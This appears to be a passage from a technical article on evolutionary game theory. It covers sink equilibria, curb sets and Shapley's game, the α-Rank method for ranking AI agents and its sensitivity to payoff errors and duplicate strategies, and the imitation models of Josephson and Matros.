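| C | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

C always yields 1. Tossing a coin between H and T yields 2 on average whatever the opponent does, so C is never a best reply. The minimal curb set therefore consists of the four profiles without C. But a player who loses at matching pennies earns nothing and gains by switching to C, so the smallest product set closed under better replies is the whole game. The sink equilibrium contains every profile except (C, C), eight in all, because no arrow leads to (C, C).

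Balkenborg and colleagues think a person who knows how everyone is playing is unlikely to choose C, which seems right for people who work out best replies. But if everyone in a population of imitators is losing and the only mutant plays C, the mutant is the most successful member, and under strong selection the others will copy it.

So far this only adds profiles to the prediction, but after a small change to the game it removes some. If both players earn 3 at (C, C) instead of 1, this profile becomes a strict equilibrium and the only sink. From (H, H), player 2 can improve from 0 to 1 by switching to C, and player 1 can then improve from 2 to 3 by doing the same. Players who use only best replies never take the first of these steps, and can cycle through the four heads-and-tails profiles forever. Those profiles remain a minimal curb set, even though none of them belongs to a sink equilibrium.

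Biggar and Shames describe a zero-sum game with the same property. They also cite work by Amiet and colleagues on games with random payoffs, in which a walk along better replies very probably reaches a pure equilibrium if there is one, while a walk along best replies is likely to get stuck in a cycle. Restricting the preference graph to best replies never reduces the number of sinks, because no best reply leaves a sink of the preference graph, so each of these sinks contains at least one sink of the best-reply graph.

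Results about sink equilibria under best replies therefore do not automatically carry over to imitation. Goemans and colleagues construct an n-player game in which best-reply play always ends in outcomes n times worse for society than the optimum, although all Nash equilibria are close to the optimum. Each player has one responsible strategy and several irresponsible ones. When the others play pure strategies, one of the irresponsible strategies always gives the highest payoff, and a player who knows what the others are playing can pick it. If the others randomise, any particular irresponsible strategy will probably fail, so the responsible strategy is better. The result is less bleak with better replies, because a player whose irresponsible strategy has failed gets a payoff of zero and can already gain by switching to the responsible one. The sink therefore includes responsible behaviour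 too.

The meaning of "sink equilibrium" also varies. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) uses the term for the stationary distribution of a random walk along best replies rather than for the set of profiles.

### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a 3×3 game as a counterexample to a learning rule called fictitious play, under which players choose the best reply to the average of their opponent's past play. With the payoffs that Abbadi and colleagues use, and one way of labelling the strategies, it looks like this:

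| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players earn nothing if they choose the same letter. At every other profile one of them earns 2 and the other earns 1, and the one who earns 1 has exactly one way to improve. From (A, B), player 1 moves to C. Player 2 then earns 1 and moves to A, after which player 1 moves to B, and so on through

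(A, B) → (C, B) → (C, A) → (B, A) → (B, C) → (A, C) → (A, B).

These six profiles are the only sink equilibrium, because arrows lead from the three profiles with matching letters into the cycle and none leads back. The sink includes every strategy of both players but not every combination of them, so it is not a product set. The smallest product set closed under better replies and the only curb set both contain all nine profiles.

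In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each letter with probability 1/3. They choose the same letter a third of the time, and each earns 1 on average. On the cycle, their payoffs always total 3. Biggar and Shames use this game to answer the criticism that a set of profiles must be a vaguer prediction than an equilibrium. The equilibrium gives positive probability to all nine profiles, including three that both players want to leave, while the sink excludes those three.

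This result depends on the absence of ties. If every payoff of 1 becomes 0 and every 2 becomes 1, the cycle remains, but the player who earns 0 can now move to a matching profile without loss, so all nine profiles belong to the sink.

The following table compares the concepts on games with two players. "Safe option" is matching pennies with the strategy C.

| Game | Strict equilibria | Sink equilibria | Smallest product sets closed under better replies | Minimal curb sets |
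|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | Each strict equilibrium | Each strict equilibrium | Each strict equilibrium |
| Matching pennies | None | All 4 profiles | All 4 profiles | All 4 profiles |
| Shapley's game | None | 6 of 9 profiles | All 9 profiles | All 9 profiles |
| Safe option, (C, C) pays 1 | None | 8 of 9 profiles | All 9 profiles | The 4 profiles without C |
| Safe option, (C, C) pays 3 | 1 | The strict equilibrium | The strict equilibrium | The strict equilibrium; the 4 profiles without C |

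### Games whose sinks are single profiles

In many games that economists study, the sink equilibria are pure Nash equilibria. A game is an ordinal potential game if one can assign a number to each profile so that a player's change of strategy raises the number exactly when it raises that player's payoff. Congestion games, in which drivers choose between roads that get slower with traffic, are an example. If there are no ties, every arrow leads to a higher number, so the preference graph has no cycles and every sink is a single profile. Conversely, if the graph has no cycles, numbering each profile by the length of the longest path that ends there gives a potential.

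A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one path of better replies leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. Such a game may still have cycles. Without ties, a game is weakly acyclic exactly when every sink is a single profile. Any sink of a weakly acyclic game contains a path to a pure equilibrium, and no arrow leaves that equilibrium, so it is the whole sink. Conversely, a path leads from every profile to a sink, and a sink with one profile is a strict equilibrium. Young's original definition is more restrictive because it requires a path of best replies. The game with the safe option is weakly acyclic when the payoff from (C, C) is 3, but it does not satisfy Young's definition.

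Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Johnston and colleagues suggesting that weak acyclicity is common. Among random games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are weakly acyclic approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of players grows, if each player has relatively few strategies. However, real games are not random, and the result does not cover games without a pure equilibrium.

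### The cost of finding sinks

Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Swim till You Sink* that all sink equilibria can be found from the full payoff table in time nearly proportional to the table's size. The preference graph can be much larger than the table. If two players have 1,000 strategies each, there are a million profiles but about a billion arrows. Most of these arrows are redundant. For each player and each choice by the opponent, one can sort the player's strategies by payoff, draw an arrow from each strategy only to the next one up, and join tied strategies in a loop. This leaves at most four million arrows and doesn't change which profiles are reachable from which. A standard algorithm then finds the components in linear time. Finding a Nash equilibrium from the same table is PPAD-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known.

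Games with many players are different because their full payoff tables are too large to write down. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. With 50 players, two strategies each and three neighbours per player, 800 numbers describe the game, but it has about 10¹⁵ pure profiles. Hakim and colleagues show that computing the sink equilibria of graphical games is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. In *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) ask the narrower question of whether one can check that a given profile belongs to a sink, again for games with short descriptions.

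Players may also need a very long time to reach a sink. Goemans and colleagues show that in some games, even the shortest path of best replies from certain profiles to a sink is exponentially long. Play in such a game may take too long to reach a sink for the sink equilibrium to be a useful prediction.

### Large sinks

Balkenborg and colleagues object that in many games even the smallest product sets closed under better replies are very large, which limits their predictive power. Sink equilibria are sometimes smaller, as in Shapley's game, but the objection applies to them too. Biggar and Shames report that a two-player zero-sum game always has exactly one sink equilibrium, and that this sink equilibrium contains every profile if the game's only Nash equilibrium uses all the strategies. The sink equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors therefore excludes no combination of moves.

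A sink can even contain strictly dominated strategies. Biggar and Shames give the preference graph of a 2×3 game in which this happens, and the following payoffs have the same effect:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| B | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 always earns more from M than from R, yet all six profiles belong to the sink. At (T, L), player 2 earns 1 and can improve to 2 by playing R. Player 1 then gains by switching to B, which leads to (B, R). A player who compared all three strategies at (T, L) would choose M instead of R. But a population of imitators may produce an R-mutant before an M-mutant, and will then play R until a mutant tries a better strategy.

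Whether a sink is too large therefore depends on the process it is meant to describe. For imitators with rare mutations, leaving out R would be a mistake. Under fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, dominated strategies disappear in the long run, as Biggar and Shames point out, so for these processes the sink includes too much. (Biggar and Papadimitriou show that it can also include too little for the replicator dynamic.)

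The objection is hardest to answer when the sink contains every profile in the game. A mixed equilibrium that uses every strategy also allows every profile, but it gives their frequencies, which an observer can check. The sink equilibrium only lists the profiles. Their frequencies come from the random walk that imitators make among them, which depends on more than the preference graph. In matching pennies, for instance, the frequencies depend on which population mutates more often, although the two players have symmetric positions in the graph.

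## Strong selection turns pairwise imitation into a walk along better replies

Omidshafiei and colleagues derive the frequencies of the profiles in a sink from a model in which people compare their payoffs in pairs. They designed the model, called α-Rank, to rank AI agents that play games against each other. As selection becomes strong, their chain on the pure profiles turns into a random walk along the arrows of the preference graph.

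### Copying by pairwise comparison

Mutations are again so rare that at most one population is mixed at any time. At each step two randomly drawn members of a population compare payoffs. If the first earns f and the second earns g, the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(g − f))).

This is the Fermi rule, and α is the selection strength. If α = 0, people copy half the time whatever the payoffs. If α = 1, they copy 73% of the time when copying would raise their payoff by 1, and 27% of the time when it would lower their payoff by 1.

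Suppose a single mutant appears whose strategy earns Δ more than the incumbents' strategy, where Δ is negative if the mutant does worse. With separate populations, Δ does not change as the mutant's strategy spreads. The number of mutants can change only when a mutant and an incumbent meet, and each is equally likely to be the one who considers copying. If it is the incumbent, it copies the mutant with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)). If it is the mutant, it copies the incumbent with probability 1/(1 + e^(αΔ)). The number of mutants is therefore e^(−αΔ) times as likely to fall as to rise, however many mutants there are.

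The general formula for the fixation probability then has the denominator

1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ).

This is a geometric series, so

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)).

For a tie, ρ is again 1/m. The Moran process with exponential fitness gives the same probabilities, because its fitness ratio is e^(αΔ). The two copying rules therefore lead to the same long-run distribution when mutations are rare.

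The table shows the fixation probability in a population of 50.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss of 1 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²¹³ | 0 |

For a gain, both exponentials in the formula vanish as α grows, so the formula tends to 1. Incumbents who meet a mutant then always copy it, and mutants never copy incumbents. For a loss of size d, the formula is approximately e^(−(m−1)αd), which goes to zero. In a tie, α has no effect, since each of the m members is equally likely to have its strategy take over. The size of a gain or loss affects only how large α must be before the limit is a good approximation. For a gain of 0.01, α must be a hundred times as large as for a gain of 1.

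### The limiting walk

In α-Rank, every change of strategy by a single player is equally likely to be the next mutation. Let D be the number of such changes, which is the sum over all roles of the number of strategies minus one. In the limit of infinite α, the chain moves from a profile s to a profile t that differs in one player's strategy with probability

- 1/D, if that player gains;
- 1/(mD), if that player's payoff stays the same;
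- 0, if that player loses.

Otherwise it stays at s. The moves with positive probability are exactly the arrows of the preference graph.

The recurrent classes of this chain are the sink equilibria, because no arrow leaves a sink equilibrium and paths of arrows connect all its profiles. Every other profile is transient, because a path of arrows leads from it to some sink equilibrium and no path leads back.

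Omidshafiei and colleagues call a sink equilibrium with a random walk on its profiles a Markov–Conley chain, after the mathematician Charles Conley. At each profile, all strict improvements have the same probability, and all ties share a smaller one. The definition does not fix the ratio of the second to the first, but the proof of the paper's central theorem sets it to 1/m. The theorem is that the limiting chain of the imitation model coincides with the Markov–Conley chain. This holds only within a sink, because the limiting chain also covers the transient profiles and can contain several Markov–Conley chains.

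A simple coordination game with two players and two strategies has two Markov–Conley chains, one for each strict equilibrium, as does the battle of the sexes. The paper mistakenly says it has five. Five is the number of chain components of the game's replicator dynamic, which are roughly the sets the dynamic can keep returning to if it receives tiny pushes. Here they are the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium.

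### One sink or several

As α grows, the transition probabilities converge to those of the limiting walk, so any limit of the stationary distributions is stationary for the walk and gives transient profiles no weight. The share of time that populations spend outside the sinks therefore goes to zero, and the proportions within each sink approach those of the walk. When a game has only one sink, the theorem fully determines the long-run outcome, and the profiles that keep positive weight are exactly those in the sink.

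With several sinks, the limiting walk is no longer irreducible, and any division of weight between the sinks is stationary. In the battle of the sexes, two equally large populations spend equal time at the two equilibria for every finite α, but for the limiting walk, 90% at the ballet and 10% at the rugby is also stationary. Only changes that lower a player's payoff can move play from one sink to another, and in the limit their probability is zero. Which sinks keep weight depends on how fast those probabilities vanish, which can't be determined from the limiting walk.

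For this reason α-Rank normally uses a large but finite α. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. Pieroth and Bichler (2022), in *α-Rank-Collections*, keep doubling α until the computer can no longer find a stationary distribution. This can happen early, because with 50 members per population and payoff differences of 1, the probability of a harmful change is too small for standard computer arithmetic once α exceeds about 15. The alternative is to set α to infinity and give every harmful change a small fixed probability.

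### How much time each profile gets

The weights inside a sink depend on how many arrows lead out of each profile and where they go. Take again the game in which player 2 always earns more from M than from R, although all six profiles belong to the sink:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| B | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

There are no ties, so the walk follows every arrow with the same probability. In the stationary distribution, the walk leaves each profile as often as it enters it. The weight of a profile times the number of arrows out of it must therefore equal the total weight of the profiles with an arrow into it:

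- 2λ(T, L) = λ(B, L)
- λ(T, M) = λ(T, L) + λ(T, R)
- 2λ(T, R) = λ(T, L)
- λ(B, L) = λ(B, M) + λ(B, R)
- λ(B, M) = λ(T, M) + λ(B, R)
- 2λ(B, R) = λ(T, R)

If (B, R) has weight 1, then (T, R) has weight 2, (T, L) has 4, (B, L) has 8, (T, M) has 6 and (B, M) has 7, for a total of 28. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses T with probability 1/3 and player 2 chooses L and M with probability 1/2 each.

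| Profile | Arrows out | Share of time in the walk | Probability in the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 2 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| (T, M) | 1 | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| (T, R) | 2 | 7.1% | 0 |
| (B, L) | 1 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| (B, M) | 1 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| (B, R) | 2 | 3.6% | 0 |

Player 2's population spends 11% of its time on R, a strategy that no Nash equilibrium can include. The two populations' choices are also correlated. Player 1's population plays T two thirds of the time when player 2's population plays R, but one third of the time when it plays L. Players randomise independently in a mixed equilibrium, so no mixed equilibrium of any game could produce this correlation.

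The two predictions can differ much more, because the walk depends only on the order of each player's payoffs. Suppose player 1 earns 9 instead of 1 at (T, L). No arrow changes, so the walk keeps the same weights. But the equilibrium probability that player 2 chooses L falls from 50% to 10%, because player 1 is now indifferent at 10%.

Omidshafiei and colleagues give an example of a single population playing a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. In the Nash equilibrium, the three strategies have probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but under strong selection the population spends a third of its time on each. Each strategy loses to exactly one other, so the population takes equally long on average to leave each one. At intermediate values of α, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, and the population plays paper most often.

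Ties make the weights depend on population size, and play can be nearly always at one profile of a sink equilibrium that contains many. Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and player 2 wins 1 if they differ, except that player 2 also earns 1 when both coins show heads. Nobody can gain by leaving (H, H), so it is a Nash equilibrium. But player 2 can switch to tails without loss, and better replies then lead from (H, T) through (T, T) and (T, H) back to (H, H), so all four profiles still form one sink. If the other three profiles have weight 1 each, (H, H) must have weight m + 1, because the net flow from (H, H) to (H, T) is 1/m times the difference between their weights. With populations of 50, play is at (H, H) for 51/54 of the time, or 94%.

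### Ranking AI agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues rank agents by treating each one as a pure strategy in an empirical game, whose payoffs come from matches between the agents. They score each profile by the share of time the imitation process spends there in the long run, as given by the stationary distribution.

One example is Kuhn poker, a small version of poker in which each player receives one card. It has three players with four strategies each. Strategy 0 plays at random, and each later strategy is an approximate best reply to the average of the earlier ones. Of the 64 profiles, the most common is (2, 3, 3), where the first player uses an older strategy, with 22% of the time. The profile in which everyone uses the latest strategy comes second with 14%. With four players there are 256 profiles, and the most common one gets only 8% of the time, so it is a poor guide to how the game will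 usually go.

The best-known results come from the single-population version. In a ranking of 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero, taken at different stages of training, the last snapshot comes first with a score of 39%. Later snapshots do not always rank higher. A snapshot from about 86% of the way through training comes fifth, ahead of snapshots from 89%, 90% and 93%.

Unlike the Elo rating used in chess, α-Rank can handle cycles, such as three agents that beat each other in a circle. Elo cannot represent these because it gives each player one number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two players' numbers. α-Rank also works for any number of players, but the number of profiles grows quickly. Pieroth and Bichler report that a single ranking took 0.03 seconds for five players with two strategies each, and more than six minutes for five players with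 six strategies each (7,776 profiles).

### A small error can change the ranking

Wellman and colleagues stress that the payoffs of an empirical game are estimates from noisy and often sparse data. For infinite α, an estimation error matters only if it reverses an arrow, but then the effect can be very large. The table illustrates this with the modified matching pennies game, listing the share of time at (H, H) in populations of 50 for different values of player 2's payoff there.

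| Player 2's payoff at (H, H) | α = 10 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 78% | 25% |
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 1.01 | 99.8% | 100% |

At 0.99, player 2 gains by switching to tails, and the walk cycles through the four profiles at an even pace. At 1.01, (H, H) is a strict equilibrium and the only sink. Pieroth and Bichler prove that the weights change smoothly with the payoffs for any finite α, and note that the limit for infinite α need not be continuous. A moderate α therefore makes a ranking less sensitive to small payoff errors, but it also moves the ranking away from the sink equilibria.

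If the true payoff is exactly 1, more data does not help at infinite α. The estimates will almost always differ slightly in one direction or the other, so the computed share will be 25% or 100% instead of the correct 94%.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculate how many matches are enough when there are no ties. Suppose all payoffs lie between −M and M, and any two strategies of a player differ by at least Δ in their payoffs against every choice by the others. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of the true payoff, all the arrows point the right way. With K players and |S| profiles, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of matches per profile exceeds

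8 · (M²/Δ²) · log(2|S|K/δ).

For two players with ten agents each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, this requires about 7,200 matches per profile if the smallest difference is 0.1. If the smallest difference is 0.01, it requires about 720,000 matches per profile, or 72 million across all 100 profiles.

Their guarantee for finite α holds without such a minimum difference, but it is far too pessimistic to use. For a two-player game with two strategies per player and payoffs in the same range, it requires about 10⁹⁹ matches per profile to get every weight within 0.1 with 95% confidence when α = 1 and the populations have 50 members each. In their experiments with simulated soccer and Kuhn poker, around 1,000 matches per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings.

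In practice, nobody knows the smallest payoff difference in advance. Rowland and colleagues propose an adaptive method, ResponseGraphUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for every payoff and samples until the two intervals for each possible change of strategy no longer overlap. If two of the compared payoffs are exactly equal, it may never stop. The soccer game has ten agents and requires 900 such comparisons, and the stricter versions of the method used up their whole budget of 100,000 matches. Rankings varied more between repeated runs in the poker game than in soccer. Rowland and colleagues suspect this is because more of poker's payoff differences are close to zero.

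They also show how to report the remaining uncertainty. Given a confidence interval for each payoff, they compute the lowest and highest weight a profile could have under any payoffs within the intervals. An evaluator can then see whether the data separates two agents or their order depends on an arrow that could point either way.

Many arrows have no effect on the ranking. If a game has one strict equilibrium as its only sink, reversing an arrow between two transient profiles often changes nothing. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, use this to estimate the ranking from fewer matches. Their method starts with a probability distribution over the possible payoffs, which implies a distribution over rankings, and then chooses the match with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the ranking. Choosing matches this way takes much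 more computation. For a game with 16 payoffs, the method computes 80,000 rankings to choose one match. Rashid and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile when matches take a long time, as in the video game Dota 2, where one match can last two hours.

Their single-population version also gives ties a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/m. Using 1/2 in the modified matching pennies game would reduce the share of (H, H) from 94% to 50%. Two programs that compute α-Rank can therefore give different results for a game with ties, even with identical payoffs.

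Pieroth and Bichler study a different kind of uncertainty, in which payoffs actually vary because people want different things. They compute a ranking for each possible set of payoffs and average the rankings. In one example, two players dispute a resource. With probability p, a player prefers to fight whatever the opponent does. Otherwise, the player prefers to retreat if the opponent fights. Both players fight in the long run if both have the first kind of preferences, so that outcome has an average weight of p². Even with p = 0.98, the players reach a different outcome about 4% of the time.

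### Recent use and the problem of copies

Researchers still use α-Rank. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to combinations of policies in games that unfold over time. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the infinite-α version to compare 16 game-playing algorithms within each game, then combines the results across games with a voting method.

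The second of these studies has a target of about 17,100 matches for each game with three or four players. Sixteen algorithms can form 816 line-ups of three if an algorithm may appear more than once. If the matches are spread evenly, each line-up gets about 21, and its estimated win rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points. By the standard of Rowland and colleagues, 21 matches are too few to determine the direction of arrows between algorithms of similar strength. Combining many games may average out some of the errors.

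A method that ignores cycles may also do better when data is scarce. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) measures how quickly the errors of several ranking methods fall as results come in, using synthetic data and agents that play Atari games. Elo proved consistently reliable in practice despite its known theoretical failures, but a newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did significantly better on the Atari data.

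Even if the payoffs are exact, adding a copy of a strategy to a game can still change the ratings. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deviation Ratings* that it should not, because otherwise evaluators have to remove redundant agents and tasks by hand, and people can manipulate a ranking by submitting many similar entries. They give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, where anyone could submit many similar prompts that suit a particular model.

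α-Rank does not have this property, as ordinary matching pennies shows. All four profiles have equal weight there, so heads and tails tie for both players. Now give player 1 a second strategy, H′, that is identical to H. When player 1 is losing with tails, two changes lead to a win instead of one, so play leaves (T, H) twice as fast as it leaves (T, T). In the new stationary distribution, (T, T) has weight 2 and each of the other five profiles has weight 1. Player 1's population plays tails 3/7 of the time and each version of heads 2/7 of the time, so tails now ranks first. For player 2, tails rises from 50% to 57%, although player 2's own strategies have not changed.

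This result can be correct for a model of imitation, because people who pick at random from a list with two versions of heads will try heads more often. But in a ranking of agents, the list depends on what the evaluator happened to include, and it may well contain near-copies, such as successive snapshots of the same program.

Marris and colleagues propose a rating of strategies that does not change when copies of a strategy are added. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over profiles under which no player would gain on average by committing to a single strategy in advance. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from committing to it, under the equilibrium where such deviations reduce payoffs the most. These ratings always exist, are unique, and can be found by linear programming for any number of players. Unlike α-Rank's weights, they are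 not shares of time in an imitation process.

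## Imitating the best performer in a sample of past play

α-Rank is based on a model in which two people compare what their strategies earn at the same moment. People often rely instead on what has recently worked for others in their position. Josephson and Matros (2004), in *Stochastic imitation in finite games*, model this kind of imitation and also arrive at sink equilibria, under another name. A first version, Josephson and Matros (2000), appeared five years before Goemans and colleagues introduced sink equilibria.

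### The model

Each role again has its own population, which can be of any size. In each period, one randomly chosen member of each population plays the game. Everyone remembers the last z periods. Before choosing, a player randomly samples s of these periods and sees which strategy the player in the same role used each time and what it earned. The player then picks the strategy with the highest average payoff in the sample. With a small probability μ, the player instead experiments with a random strategy. Players don't need to know anything about the other roles, or even that they are in a game.

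Suppose a spotter and an archer each choose between hunting hare and hunting stag. Hare always pays 2, and stag pays 3 if both hunt it but nothing to someone who hunts it alone:

| | Archer: hare | Archer: stag |
|---|---|---|
| Spotter: hare | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Spotter: stag | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

If a spotter's sample shows that earlier spotters earned 2 from hunting hare, and 3 and 0 from hunting stag, the spotter hunts hare, because hare's average payoff is 2 and stag's is 1.5.

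The state of this process is the remembered history, a list of z profiles. Each period adds a new profile and drops the oldest. With four possible profiles and a memory of 20 periods, there are about a trillion possible histories. Only four of them, the monomorphic states, consist of a single profile repeated throughout.

### Why play ends in sink equilibria

Without experiments, a monomorphic history lasts forever, because every sample contains only one strategy per role. From any other history, play eventually reaches a monomorphic one if s is at most z/2. By chance, the players in each role may sample the same s periods s times in a row and copy the same winning strategy each time. If their successors then sample only the newer periods, they see only that strategy in their role. The condition on s ensures that the original periods stay in memory long enough for this.

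Now suppose that one player experiments when the history is monomorphic. The other roles carry on as before, since they remember no alternative. What happens in the experimenter's role depends on the payoff:

- If the new strategy earned more than the old one, everyone who samples that period copies it, and it can fill the memory.
- If it earned the same, the averages are tied, and players may pick either.
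- If it earned less, the old strategy wins in every sample that contains both. With s of at least 2, every sample contains the old strategy, so the experiment leads nowhere.

One experiment can therefore move play from one profile to another exactly when the preference graph has an arrow from the first to the second. Josephson and Matros define their "better-reply graph" with weak inequalities, so ties also produce arrows. They draw arrows only to a player's next-best improvement, which doesn't affect which profiles are reachable. They use the term "construction" for a set of profiles that no arrow leaves. Their minimal constructions, which contain no smaller construction, are exactly the sink equilibria.

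Their main theorem is that as μ goes to zero, only profiles in minimal constructions keep positive probability. Comparing waiting times is one way to see this. A path of arrows leads from any profile outside the sinks into one of them. Each step takes one experiment, so reaching a sink takes on the order of 1/μ periods. Leaving a sink takes at least two experiments, the second before players forget the first, so it takes on the order of 1/μ² periods or longer. The share of time outside the sinks therefore goes to zero. Josephson and Matros prove the theorem by counting the experiments needed to reach each profile from all the others, and their proof also shows that either all profiles of a sink keep positive probability or none do.

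This model needs only the limit of rare mutations, whereas in Veller and Hayward's model every pure profile keeps some weight until selection also becomes strong, because a harmful mutant can take over by luck. In this model that can happen only if s is 1, since a player who sees a single period copies whatever it contains, and all pure profiles then survive. The theorem as printed in Josephson's thesis, *Evolution and Learning in Games* (2001), requires only that s be at most z/2, but s must also be at least 2. Matros (2001), in *Stochastic Stability and Equilibrium Selection in Games*, adds the condition that s be sufficiently large.

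The theorem does not determine how much time play spends at each profile. But if all samples are equally likely, every strict improvement has the same chance of taking over, regardless of the size of the gain. If experiments are also equally likely to produce any change of strategy, play within a sink follows a Markov–Conley chain, as in α-Rank, though the relative weight of ties can differ.

### Why copying realised payoffs favours high payoffs

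The stag hunt has two sink equilibria, one where both hunt hare and one where both hunt stag. Let s be 10 and suppose everyone hunts hare. Someone who tries stag alone earns nothing, so nobody copies them. But if a spotter and an archer happen to try stag in the same period, both earn 3, more than anyone remembers earning from hare. Later players who sample that period copy them, so two experiments are enough to establish stag.

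Once everyone hunts stag, no experiment can pay more than 3. Spotters will switch to hare only if archers fail to hunt stag so often that the average payoff from stag falls to 2. For this to happen, a spotter's sample must contain one period with hare and nine with stag, of which at least three paid nothing. This takes at least four experiments, so in the limit of rare experiments everyone hunts stag.

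In Young's model, called adaptive play, people sample their opponents' past choices and choose the best reply to them, instead of imitating the best performer. In this stag hunt, choosing stag is worthwhile only if the other player chooses it at least two thirds of the time.

| | Experiments needed to leave hare | Experiments needed to leave stag | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators, s = 10 | 2 | 4 | Stag |
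| Best repliers, s = 10 | 7 | 4 | Hare |

Pairwise comparison under strong selection also leads to hare. A lone mutant loses 2 by leaving hare but only 1 by leaving stag, so stag is easier to abandon. Play ends in a sink equilibrium under both models of imitation, but in a different one under each.

The two models give different results because people in one compare payoffs earned against the same opponents, while people in the other compare payoffs from different periods, when the opponents may have behaved differently. Suppose we subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other player hunts stag. Both players still earn 2 if they both hunt hare, but they now earn 1 each if they both hunt stag, and nothing otherwise. This doesn't change what anyone gains by switching strategy, so the preference graph and the best replies stay the same. But players who sample past payoffs now end up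 hunting hare. Josephson and Matros use a shift of this kind to show that the long-run outcome depends on more than the preference graph.

Their second theorem covers games with any number of roles. Suppose a minimal construction is a product set, and each of its profiles gives every player more than any profile outside it. If s is at most z/2 and sufficiently large, the probability of this set goes to one as μ goes to zero. With n roles, at most n experiments are enough to enter the set, because all the players may try their part of one of its profiles in the same period. The memory for each role then includes a payoff higher than any available outside the set. Leaving takes more than n experiments when s is large, since a few bad periods barely change the average of a large sample.

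The theorem applies to Basu and Weibull's version of matching pennies with a third strategy. Imitators with large samples end up at the four matching-pennies profiles, where even the loser earns more than in the strict equilibrium. Josephson and Matros also examine a variant in which player 1 gets 0 for losing, while player 2 still gets 2. When player 1 is losing, he can then switch to the third strategy without lowering his payoff, and player 2 gains by switching to it too, so the strict equilibrium becomes the only sink.

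The condition that the set be a product set is necessary, as another of their examples shows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 |
| C | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 5, 4 |

The profiles (C, b), (C, c) and (B, c) form a sink equilibrium in which both players earn more than anywhere else. Suppose play is at (C, c) and player 1 tries B. Player 1 earns the usual 5, but player 2 earns only 3. In the next period player 2 tries b and earns the usual 4, but player 1, who is back at C, earns only 2. In samples that include both periods, B now looks better than C, and b looks better than c. Players in both roles therefore switch to (B, b), where they earn nothing. If later players sample only the newest periods, they know of no alternative. Single experiments can then lead to (A, a). Leaving the sink equilibrium thus takes two experiments, as many as entering it,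 so (A, a) remains a long-run outcome alongside it.

### Two-by-two games and the speed of convergence

For games with two players and two strategies each, Josephson and Matros obtain the following long-run outcomes when samples are large enough:

- If there is one strict equilibrium, play ends there.
- If there are two and one is better for both players, only the better one survives.
- If there are two and neither is better for both, both survive.
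- If there is no pure equilibrium, all four profiles survive.

The battle of the sexes is an example of the third case. Suppose everyone goes to the ballet, until one man and one woman happen to try the rugby in the same period. The man earns 2 instead of 1, and other men copy him. The other women keep going to the ballet for a while and earn nothing there. Once their samples contain only recent periods, the one woman who earned 1 at the rugby is the most successful, and the others copy her. Play can shift this way if one side prefers the new equilibrium, and at each equilibrium one side prefers the other equilibrium.

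Since two experiments are enough for all these moves, the expected time to reach a stochastically stable state is at most a constant times 1/μ². Josephson and Matros point out that in Young's model the exponent depends on the payoffs and the sample size, and in the model of Mailath and colleagues it grows with the population. In the stag hunt with s = 10, best repliers who start with stag need four experiments to reach hare. If μ is 0.01, this takes on the order of 100 million periods, compared with 10,000 for imitators who start with hare.

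This advantage may not extend to games with many roles. If ten players must all experiment in the same period to find a better outcome, the wait is on the order of 1/μ¹⁰, or 10²⁰ periods for the same μ, so no actual population would reach the limit described by the Pareto result.

### Learners who reason about their opponents

Young proved that best repliers end up in minimal curb sets, the smallest product sets closed under best replies, if their samples are large but contain only a small part of the remembered history. As experiments become rare, only the minimal curb sets that are easiest to reach through experiments survive. In *Learning by forgetful players*, Hurkens (1994) also connected minimal curb sets with players who have limited memory and choose best replies to beliefs about recent play.

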